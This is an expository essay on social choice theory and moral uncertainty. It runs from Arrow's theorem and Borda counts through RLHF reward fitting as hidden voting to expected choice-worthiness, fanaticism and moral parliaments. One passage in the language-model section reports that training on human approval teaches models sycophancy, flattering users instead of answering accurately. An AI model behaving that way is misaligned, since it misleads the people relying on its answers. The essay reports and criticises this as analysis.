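Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting does not always produce an ordering. The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, always does, but it violates independence. With four plans, it gives each plan four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. Suppose one official ranks the plans A, D, E, F and two others rank them D, A, E, F. D gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first official now moves D to the bottom of his list, D falls to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed how they rank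 A relative to D. The official could also move D dishonestly to make A win, an objection to which Borda reportedly replied that he had designed his method for honest people.

Relaxing the first condition helps in some cases. The cycle above depends on official 3 ranking the compromise last. Each person might instead have a favourite point on the scale from free movement to confinement, and like plans less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of such people always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. If official 3 had ranked the plans D, L, A, the partial lockdown would have beaten both alternatives. But Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that majority voting tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a fixed amount and each wants the largest share.

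The theorem can also be applied to one person's criteria. Kenneth May used it in 1954 to explain why someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria can have cyclic preferences. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not undermine weighing moral values against each other, because a method for combining values does not have to handle every possible list of rankings. There is only one way to rank the plans by a value such as saving lives, whereas a voter might have ranked them differently.

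### What rankings leave out

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Lionel Robbins had persuaded many economists of this in the 1930s, writing that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen asked exactly which comparisons of utility between people a rule needs.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility holds even if interval-scale utilities measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as those utilities cannot be compared across people. Suppose that Ann's utility is 9 for x and 4 for y, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying by 0.2 and subtracting 0.8 turns these numbers into 1 and 0, and other rescalings turn them into any other pair with the larger number first. The two numbers therefore show only that Ann prefers x. Measuring how strongly she prefers it requires a third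 option for comparison, and independence does not allow the rule to use one when ranking x and y.

Allowing comparisons between people removes the impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists several kinds of comparison, and each makes possible at least one rule that satisfies the other conditions.

| What one can compare | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
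| Only each person's own ranking | None |
| The gaps within each person's scale | None |
| Levels of welfare across people | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off |
| Gains and losses across people | Add up everyone's utility |
| Whether each person is above or below a shared zero | Minimise the number of people below zero |

Grades are another way to avoid Arrow's result. If people call each plan good, acceptable or terrible, ranking plans by their median grade meets versions of all five conditions, but only if people use the words in the same way. When one person's "acceptable" may be another's "terrible", grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

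Comparisons between people can be approximate. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure in the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total suffering of the other Romans. Even if each unit of Nero's utility counted as much as a thousand units of anyone else's, his gain would not outweigh equal losses to a hundred thousand people. An analyst can therefore use a range of exchange rates between people and keep only the rankings that hold at every rate in the range, as with the official who valued free movement at between 40 and 90 lives.

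Taking account of some concerns about fairness requires still more information. Suppose one option gives two people welfare levels of 0 and 9, and another gives both of them 4. Adding the square roots of the levels, which gives priority to the worse off, favours the equal option by 4 to 3. If the zero of the scale moves so that all four levels rise by 16, the square roots sum to 9 for the unequal option and about 8.94 for the equal one, so the ranking reverses. Such a rule therefore needs a scale with a true zero. Roberts (2006) likewise warns, in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, that even when levels and differences are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

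### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

If the authority has no independent way to compare people, it can apply range normalisation to them, giving all their scales the same length. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) set each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then add up the rescaled utilities.

They derive the method from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, for preferences that include gambles. The main change is that independence no longer requires the social ranking to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dhillon gives a related derivation in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*. It requires individual and social preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and adds a weak form of independence and anonymity, which means that swapping people's names changes nothing. Harsanyi's theorem already leads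 to a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. Anonymity makes them equal once everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1.

Karni and Weymark instead add a requirement of impartiality to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people have opposed preferences of equal strength between two options, and nobody else has a preference, the options must be equally good. Suppose strength means a share of a person's own range. If Ann gains 0.3 of her range from a change, Bob loses 0.3 of his, and nobody else has a preference, then Ann's weight times 0.3 must equal Bob's weight times 0.3, so their weights are the same.

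Independence partly holds, because removing an option that is nobody's best or worst leaves every other option's total unchanged. But adding an option that someone dreads reduces her influence over the choice among ordinary options, just as plan G reduced the influence of lives saved.

A common complaint about relative utilitarianism is that it treats mild and intense preferences alike. Suppose we could measure people's gains and losses, and that confinement would take 10 units from Ann and spare Bob and Cara 1 unit of worry each. On the measured scale, free movement wins by 10 to 2. If confinement and free movement are the only options, relative utilitarianism gives each person a gap of 1 between them, and confinement wins by 2 to 1. With two options, the method is the same as majority voting, and variance normalisation would produce the same winner. Daniel Hausman also objected in 1995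 that people's best and worst options are a poor basis for comparison. It is not obviously fair to treat someone content with cheap food as exactly as well off as someone who needs caviar to be satisfied.

Defenders of relative utilitarianism can reply that citizens are owed an equal say, however intense their feelings. Measures of intensity are also biased. Sen describes destitute and oppressed people who learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what they can get. A sum of raw desires would give them less weight because they have adapted. Relative utilitarianism gives them the same utility range as everyone else, but it cannot account for wishes they have given up.

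This is a good argument about how much influence people should have, but a weaker one about who would suffer most. If Ann has an illness that makes isolation dangerous, the authority has no reason to disregard it. The authority only has to judge that her loss is more than twice as large as either of the other two gains, which doesn't require an exact measure of her suffering.

### The incentive to exaggerate

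After scaling, a person gains nothing by multiplying all her scores by a thousand, but she can still gain by changing the scores between her lowest and highest. *Comparing Utilities* likens the method to range voting, in which people score the options on a fixed scale. Suppose these are three residents' honest scores.

| | A | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
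| Farah | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The partial lockdown wins. If Dora reports 0 for it instead of 0.8, its total falls to 1.5 and her favourite, A, wins. Emil, who likes A least, can respond by raising his score for the partial lockdown from 0.5 to 1, so that it wins again by 2.0 to 1.9. As people learn to do this, their scores move towards 0 and 1. The method then turns into approval voting, in which people only accept or reject each option, and loses the information about strength of preference that was its advantage over rankings.

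No choice of scale removes the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any non-dictatorial voting method that selects one winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Designers can try to keep the reward small. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work that trains neural networks to run auctions while limiting "regret", the most anyone could gain by misreporting. Dora's regret in the example is 0.2. But the most profitable lie is hard to find, and a network can look safe in training because the search missed it.

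### Preferences about other people's lives

Even if people report their scores honestly, we still have to decide whether all of their preferences should count. Armstrong objected to simply adding up everyone's utility because many preferences concern how other people live. If three neighbours each want a fourth to give up her religion, and she wants to keep it, a sum of equally scaled preferences can go against her by 3 to 1.

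Preferences about other people's lives can conflict with personal freedom even without a hostile majority. Sen proved in 1970 that the Pareto condition and an unrestricted domain are incompatible with letting each person decide even a few matters of their own. In his example, a prude and a lewd acquaintance could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the acquaintance reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the acquaintance reading it, so the Pareto condition ranks those two options in that order, which completes a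 cycle.

Armstrong considers leaving out all preferences about other people. The cycle then disappears, because the prude has no say over his acquaintance's reading. A major drawback is that this also discards the wish that others should have basic rights, and most preferences about what kind of society to live in. Alternatively, he suggests leaving out only preferences for other people's suffering. A preference for punishment could still count if the aim was deterrence or retribution owed to a victim, but not if it was justice in the abstract. He thinks people might well agree to this, because they often care more about running their own lives than about controlling other people's. He acknowledges that the line is hard to draw, since someone who wants higher status than her neighbours may, in effect, want them to have less.

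The narrower exclusion seems better for a public authority, but it does not protect the woman with the three neighbours if they sincerely believe that giving up her religion would be good for her. She would need a right that the sum cannot override. Benevolent preferences can also distort the sum. If ten friends each want a patient to get a bed, counting their wishes as well as the patient's gives popular people more weight than lonely ones.

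### Voting inside a language model

Developers of language models combine people's values whenever they train on pooled judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person usually sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward r, a score for each reply, to the picks of many people, then train the model to produce replies with high rewards. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that reply y beats reply z equal to

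1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared scale. If people really disagree, fitting the formula amounts to holding a vote. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, June 2026) shows that this vote is a Borda count if three conditions hold: the developer knows what share of people prefers each reply to each other reply, the developer can give each reply its own reward, and a best fit with finite rewards exists. A reply's Borda score is then the average share of people who prefer it to a reply drawn at random.

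Suppose people ask a chatbot what to do about an epidemic. It can recommend free movement, set out both sides, or recommend confinement. Sixty per cent of people rank these replies in that order, from best to worst. The other 40 per cent like the balanced reply best and the free-movement reply least.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
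| Free movement against balanced | 60% | 42% |
| Free movement against confinement | 60% | 78% |
| Balanced against confinement | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for the balanced reply, 1.24 for the free-movement reply and 0 for the confinement reply. The balanced reply gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the free-movement reply to each of the others.

At the best fit, no small change in any one reward improves the result, which is true only when each reply's average predicted share equals its average actual share. For the free-movement reply, the predicted shares of 42 and 78 average to 60, as do the actual shares of 60 and 60. Both averages are 70 for the balanced reply and 20 for the confinement reply. Raising a reply's reward raises its predicted share against every rival, so the rewards must be in the same order as these averages, which are the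 Borda scores.

Developers can change the voting rule without noticing. Some replace each comparison's split with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the free-movement reply would then come first.

### Broken conditions and proposed repairs

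Like variance normalisation, the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. If the set of replies includes three paraphrases of the free-movement reply, and people are evenly divided between the versions, each version's Borda score is 0.54 and the balanced reply's falls to 0.52. The majority's favourite now wins because the model happened to word it in four ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight in the fitting to replies that closely resemble others, so that a group of paraphrases together has the influence of a single reply. Someone must define how similar two replies are, and the outcome depends on that definition.

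The learned reward can even violate the Pareto condition. In practice, a reward model cannot set each reply's reward independently, because it computes rewards from features that many replies share. Adjusting it for one comparison therefore affects others. The survey reports a proof that, for a broad family of fitting methods with linear rewards, there are cases in which everyone prefers one of two replies but the model gives the other a higher reward. The proof does not show how common these cases are. Every standard voting rule avoids this error.

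Pooled comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half the people pick each reply, everyone may be indifferent, or two groups may be bitterly opposed. One comparison per person is not enough to find the best reply under a rule that multiplies people's utilities, and so favours replies that suit everyone fairly well. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, because they show which preferences occur together in the same people.

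Another proposed repair, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't combine people's preferences into a single reward. It chooses the mix of replies with the best worst-case chance of being preferred to any other mix. For the three officials with cyclic preferences, it would recommend each plan a third of the time, which at least reflects their unresolved disagreement. When one reply beats every other reply by a majority, the method always gives that reply, so in the epidemic example it would always recommend free movement, the reply that 40 per cent of people like least.

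The argument for Nash learning concerns how badly a method can do when its only data are people's choices between replies. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and let η measure how reliably people pick the reply they like better. The survey divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility each method delivers in its worst case. For large η, this ratio is at most about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower one. For the standard method, the ratio is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². The ratio grows with η because people who always pick the reply they like better don't reveal how much they prefer it.

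In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) try to recover strength of preference from the comparisons. Standard training assumes that all preferences are equally strong, so common but weak ones can outweigh rare but strong ones. Their method lets strength vary and learns its distribution from the data. On a dataset built to capture diverse values, it improved the average result across demographic groups while keeping the overall average about the same. But the method infers strength from how decisively people's choices follow the rewards, and Sen's analysis implies that someone who chooses more decisively than her neighbour may not have more at stake.

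### Averages, the worst-off group and shares of opinion

Suppose utilities are comparable after all. In the chatbot example, suppose the majority values the free-movement reply at 1, the balanced reply at 0.3 and the confinement reply at 0, while the minority values the balanced reply at 1, the confinement reply at 0.5 and the free-movement reply at 0. The table compares three aims.

| Aim | What the model replies | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
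|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always free movement | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Best single reply for the worst-off group | Always balanced | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Match the shares of favourites | Free movement 60%, balanced 40% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The reply with the highest average gives the minority nothing, and its average is 0.02 higher than that of the balanced reply. The Borda count would have chosen the balanced reply here, so fitting one reward to everyone does not reliably maximise the average.

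An average can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80 per cent prefer an option and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still predicts the overall 50-50 split perfectly. Imai and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in two datasets. A model trained in the standard way tended to fit the preferences of under-represented education groups less well, and the overall average hid this because those groups had supplied few comparisons.

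Protecting the worst-off group denies the majority most of what it wanted. If the model may vary its replies, recommending free movement 41 per cent of the time gives both groups a utility of about 0.59, which is a much better compromise. Both versions require comparing levels of utility between groups, and the result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Using smaller groups reveals more neglect, but, as Wu and Bodhwani note, each group then has fewer respondents, which makes the estimates less certain.

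Matching the shares of opinion preserves minority views, but only on average. Each user gets one reply drawn at random, so two people who ask the same question may get opposite advice. The method also takes no account of whether a view is right. If a fifth of people believed a false claim about a vaccine, the model would repeat it a fifth of the time.

Wu and Bodhwani describe two other aims that avoid a single answer. A model can present the range of views that people hold, or follow the perspective a user specifies. Both suit a chatbot better than a health authority, which has to choose one plan for everyone.

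Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as the main target. They would train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow for plural values only within those limits. Their best evidence is sycophancy. People say they want accurate answers but reward a model for agreeing with them, so training on approval teaches it to flatter. This is a convincing reason not to settle facts by vote, but it helps less with trading freedom against lives, because the officials could agree on every fact about the epidemic and still rank the plans in a cycle. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs open to legitimate disagreement, so the authority would still need a rule for combining the officials' rankings.

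## Weighing rival moral theories

The officials in the last section disagreed with each other, but a single official can face a similar conflict if she is unsure which moral theory is right. She may think it 60% likely that the authority should save as many lives as it can, and 40% likely that it must never confine people who have done nothing wrong. These degrees of belief, or credences, can serve as weights in a utility function that combines the theories' scores.

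Some philosophers deny that such doubts matter, because they think a person ought to do what the true theory requires, whatever she believes. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) responds with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral importance, but she is not sure. Ordering the risotto is permissible either way and ordering the foie gras may be wrong, so there seems to be a clear sense in which she ought to order the risotto, even if animal welfare turns out not to matter.

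### Expected choice-worthiness

Jane's case is easy because neither theory counts against the risotto. When theories conflict, the most widely defended rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which is the average of an option's scores under the theories, weighted by credence:

EC(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i, and uᵢ(x) is the choice-worthiness of x according to that theory.

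In an example of MacAskill's, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and three patients, a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it, Greg recovers almost completely, which is worth 99 compared with 100 for a full cure, and each chimpanzee recovers halfway. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to have no value or to matter as much as a human's.

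| Option | Chimpanzees don't matter (50%) | Chimpanzees matter equally (50%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

(MacAskill's table gives curing Greg a value of 0 if chimpanzees matter, apparently by mistake, since Greg's recovery is worth 100 on both views.) Splitting the drug scores much higher overall than either alternative, although it is wrong according to both theories, each of which rates another option one point higher. Susan can therefore be certain that splitting the drug is wrong and still be sensible to choose it, because either alternative risks a much worse mistake.

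The main argument for the rule is that people already handle other kinds of uncertainty by averaging, including uncertainty about things that, like moral truths, are not matters of chance. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of the 1,000th digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also describe someone who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to settle that before deciding what to eat.

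### The missing exchange rate

Susan's two theories agree about the value of curing Greg, which gives them a common unit. Many theories have no such point of agreement. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a lottery winner choosing whether to give to an effective malaria charity or to her own family. She has 40% credence in an impartial theory on which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10, and 60% credence in a theory of special obligations on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family.

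But the unit of each theory is arbitrary. The winner can divide the impartial theory's scores by 100 without changing its ranking of the options or the relative gaps between them, and the family then comes out ahead by about 36 to 28. Any divisor above 33 reverses the result, and nothing in either theory favours one divisor over another.

This choice can matter a great deal, as it does when weighing average against total utilitarianism. Suppose one unit of average wellbeing counts as much as k units of total wellbeing. A world has N people with average wellbeing a, and someone can add one more person whose wellbeing is a/2.

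1. Total wellbeing rises by a/2.
2. Average wellbeing falls by (a/2)/(N + 1), which counts as k × (a/2)/(N + 1) units of total wellbeing.
3. With credence p in total utilitarianism, adding the person is better if p × (N + 1) > (1 − p) × k.

The last line explains why, in the earlier result, nearly everything depends on total utilitarianism when the scale is anchored in a world of one person (k = 1), and on average utilitarianism when it is anchored in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Setting k at eight billion balances the theories, but only in worlds of about that size. If the population were a thousand times larger, total utilitarianism would have a thousand times the influence. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) finds the rate given by k = 1 implausible and every other rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

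MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that all moral theories might be about the same underlying quantity, much as different beliefs about an object's electric charge concern one physical property. Gustafsson replies that this only moves the arbitrary choice to how one divides credence between theories. If there is a universal scale, two versions of utilitarianism can agree on every comparison even though everything matters twice as much in one as in the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so they provide no basis for dividing credence between them.

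The philosopher Stefan Riedener defends a view he calls constructivism, which holds that comparisons between theories result from reasoning well about what to do under uncertainty and do not exist before that reasoning. A version of Harsanyi's theorem shows that if someone's overall judgments satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory and respect unanimity among her theories, those judgments determine the exchange rates between the theories. For example, if the lottery winner finds the two gifts equally appropriate, then 0.4 × 990 units of the impartial theory must be worth the same as 0.6 × 20 units of the other, which makes one unit of the second worth 33 of the first. Gustafsson objects that many different sets of judgments satisfy the conditions, and that choosing among them seems arbitrary. The method also requires the judgments that an uncertain person wanted help making, so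 it is more useful to someone who is confident about a few cases and wants to apply the same rate to others.

Jennifer Carr (2020) proposes doing without theories. A person would spread her credence over how choice-worthy an option really is, whatever theory makes it so, and take the average. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, points out that the problem of comparing theories can return. Suppose someone is unsure whether to eat fish because W. D. Ross and Peter Singer would disagree about it, and he discovers the numerical function each of them has endorsed. Even if he never thinks about theories as such, he has no reason to believe that the two functions use the same unit.

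Aboodi contrasts him with a woman whose doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish still scores −1, because her disappointment is the same, but eating it scores −6. If she gives both views equal credence, eating has an expected score of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish. Her comparison is justified because she built both scales herself and used the same unit for each. An official torn between their own intuitions about freedom and lives may be able to make the same kind of comparison, but one seeking a compromise between two ethics advisers probably can't.

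### Fanaticism

Even with a common unit, a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine what she does. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this problem, called fanaticism, with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. On the utilitarian view, the lives are worth 10 and the harm is 0.01, so lying is better by 9.99. Doug also has a little credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong.

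Suppose that credence is 0.0001%, or one in a million, and that the theory is only nearly absolutist. It treats a lie as being as bad as D deaths, where D is a large but finite number. Lying has the higher expected choice-worthiness only if

0.999999 × 9.99 > 0.000001 × (D − 10)

so once D passes about 10 million, Doug must let ten people die because of a theory that he is 99.9999% sure is false. If D is infinite, any credence above zero is enough. The calculation then breaks down altogether, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has an infinitely negative or undefined expected score.

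Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the conclusion or having at most infinitesimal credence in fanatical theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions. They think absolutism is false, but if Doug gave it zero credence, no evidence could change his mind, even if all his intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection. Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. A small chance of an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers would also outweigh every other consideration, and nobody has a fully satisfactory answer to that either. This is a fair defence of the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't help Doug decide what to do.

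They also suggest that Doug might be unsure how to compare the theories. Utilitarianism and absolutism might agree on how wrong it is to lie rather than on the value of a life, in which case saving lives has enormous value for the utilitarian. With the numbers above, Doug should then lie if his credence in this way of comparing the theories is more than 1/999 of his credence in absolutism. (The book's own table uses slightly different figures and gives 1/99.) This result is more intuitive, but the method is still unintuitive because, if Doug's credence in absolutism is one in a million, a credence of about one in a billion in a particular scale can determine what he should do.

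Theories that leave some options unranked can cause a similar problem. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. On that view, saving a hundred lives is neither better nor worse than curing someone else's headache. If she ranks one option above another only when every way of filling in the missing comparison agrees, she can no longer conclude that saving the lives is better, because some of those ways give curing the headache a score of a trillion. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that nothing justifies placing such arbitrary scores on the same scale as utilitarianism.

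Makins argues that expected choice-worthiness has three problems because it relies on how much value each theory assigns to an option. It cannot include a theory such as the Ten Commandments, which gives commands but assigns no scores. It needs comparisons between the theories that do assign scores, and it must accept those scores however enormous they are. Makins would instead use how strongly a person would want the option if she supposed the theory to be true. For example, anyone can suppose that the ninth commandment is binding and consider how much she would then want to avoid lying. Her answers for different theories share a scale because they all measure the strength of one person's desires. She also need not care about a lie as much as ten million deaths just because a theory treats them as equally bad.

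Swamping can still occur, but only for people whose own desires are extreme, which Makins finds less objectionable. However, Makins's account describes what it is rational to do given what one wants, rather than what one ought to do. Someone who would care little about a moral theory even if it were true can therefore discount it without being irrational. That may suit a private decision, but a health authority has to decide what it ought to do, and a citizen who has suffered from its decision will not accept an official's indifference as a justification.

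### Following the likeliest theory

One way to avoid exchange rates is to follow the theory with the highest credence and ignore the rest. This rule is known as My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version of it in 2014. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the rule with others using the case of Kira, who is choosing dinner. The third theory's ranking of the last two dishes is an assumption added here.

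| Kira's theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie, clams, lentils |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Clams, lentils, pork pie |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentils, clams, pork pie |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Clams and lentils equal, then pork pie |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie, which Kira is 60% sure is wrong. Its recommendations also depend on how theories are counted. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She is unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as one only if she is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. By that test the 98 versions count separately, so utilitarianism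 is her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions. Gustafsson answers that if the versions plainly belong together, there must be a better principle for grouping theories, and the rule could use that instead. This reply is incomplete until someone states the principle.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem. Kira would choose the clams, which have a 50% chance of being right. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the three welfare theories share a unit, and Kira would enjoy the clams more than the lentils by 1 unit. She then has 80% credence that eating the clams gains 1 unit and 10% credence that it causes some harm h to the clams. Expected choice-worthiness is higher for the lentils once h exceeds 8, but the clams remain the option most likely to be right even if h is a million.

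### Theories that only rank

MacAskill and his co-authors recommend the Borda rule for theories that rank options without measuring the gaps. Each theory scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The scores are then multiplied by credence and added. For Kira, the clams get

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

and the other two dishes get −0.4 each. The rule gives weight to every theory, and it can stop an absolutist theory from swamping the rest, because lying can fall only to the bottom of the list of options.

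Carr presents the best objection in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Suppose someone can donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. Any theory worth considering implies a far larger gap between the last two options than between the first two. The Borda rule scores them 2, 0 and −2, so the missing dollar counts as much as the bombing. Carr doubts that a theory that only ranks options could ever be credible. She thinks the theories people describe this way usually contain some rough information about the size of the gaps, and she represents them with sets of choice-worthiness functions, like the range of exchange rates used earlier for the undecided official. Such a set may leave many options unranked. For a theory that does only rank options, Carr accepts that the method would generally rule out only options that are no better on any theory and worse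 on some.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) offered another approach, developed with Toby Ord, which he called "a kind of metaphor". Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

Newberry and Ord specify the voting rule. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives small parties something to bargain with. But the option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of drawing an option that almost nobody supports.

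Suppose a person has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another. Option X scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 10, and Z scores 7 on both. If every delegate votes for their favourite, the lottery gives the first theory's delegates an expected score of 6 and the second theory's delegates 4. Both groups do better by agreeing on Z, so Z wins. If the delegates had known that a majority vote would decide the outcome, the first theory's delegates could have forced through X.

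A theory's share of delegates matches its credence, however high the stakes are under that theory, so a theory with a credence of one in a million gets one seat in a million. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the lentils, since none strongly objects to that dish.

They also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than expected choice-worthiness, which is a weighted sum and so can never select an option in a dent in the frontier. Their own voting rule does not clearly have this advantage. If Z scored 4.5 on both theories, it would lie in such a dent, but the larger party, which expects 6 from the lottery, would refuse Z. The lottery's two expected scores add up to 10 whatever the credences, so any compromise whose scores add up to 9 leaves at least one party worse off. A parliament could choose Z under different rules, but someone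 would have to specify and justify them.

Newberry and Ord regard inconsistency as a major theoretical problem. Three theories held with equal credence can produce the same majority cycle as the three officials who could not agree on a plan. If the parliament meets separately for each decision, its delegates also cannot concede a question they think minor to win one they think vital. A single meeting to plan a whole life would solve this, but nobody could do the calculation.

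### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imaginary debate with a formula. They use the Nash product, with each theory's gain over a baseline raised to the power of its credence:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

The units cancel, as they do in ordinary bargaining. Splitting one theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence. The baseline is as hard to justify here as it was for one person's values. One candidate is each theory's lowest possible score.

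When two theories disagree about which of two options is better, the best mix under that baseline gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. Doug would lie with 99.9999% probability, so a nearly absolutist theory could not dominate his decision. But moderate differences in stakes don't affect the probabilities either. Someone 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism would eat it 60% of the time, however little she enjoyed it.

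Stakes begin to matter when the person considers several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The pairs show the scores under each theory, in that order.

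| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, under the bargaining rule she should let two die and give to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on each theory. If she considers them separately, she should toss a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. The rule therefore works well only for someone who has already grouped the right decisions together, and people do not face all their decisions at once. Expected choice-worthiness avoids this problem if its exchange rates stay fixed and the theories treat the two decisions as separate.

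Bargaining seems more attractive for dividing money. Someone torn between a charity for people and a charity for animals often wants to give to both, and if each theory's score rises in proportion to spending, dividing the money in proportion to credence maximises the Nash product. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that tossing a weighted coin and sending the whole sum to one charity does equally well by this measure, which is not what people who split their donations usually want. Later proposals divide the resources directly. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes giving each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to credence and letting the theories trade. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor who gives 60% of her earnings to global health because she has 60% credence in the theory that favours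 it. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, but a health authority cannot combine 60% of a confinement plan with 40% of free movement for the same people without creating a different plan.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choice-worthiness. In the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave the question open.

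In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built such rules into agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agents were trained to act under moral uncertainty in simple simulated versions of the trolley problem. One method gave the theories competing votes, and the other scaled their scores by variance. Uncertainty helped to curb the extreme behaviour that came from following one theory, but the experiments did not settle how to trade off rewards that have no common unit.

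### Worse by every theory's lights

The alternatives to expected choice-worthiness all try to avoid comparing units across theories. Gustafsson now argues that all of them, including the rule he once defended, fail for this reason.

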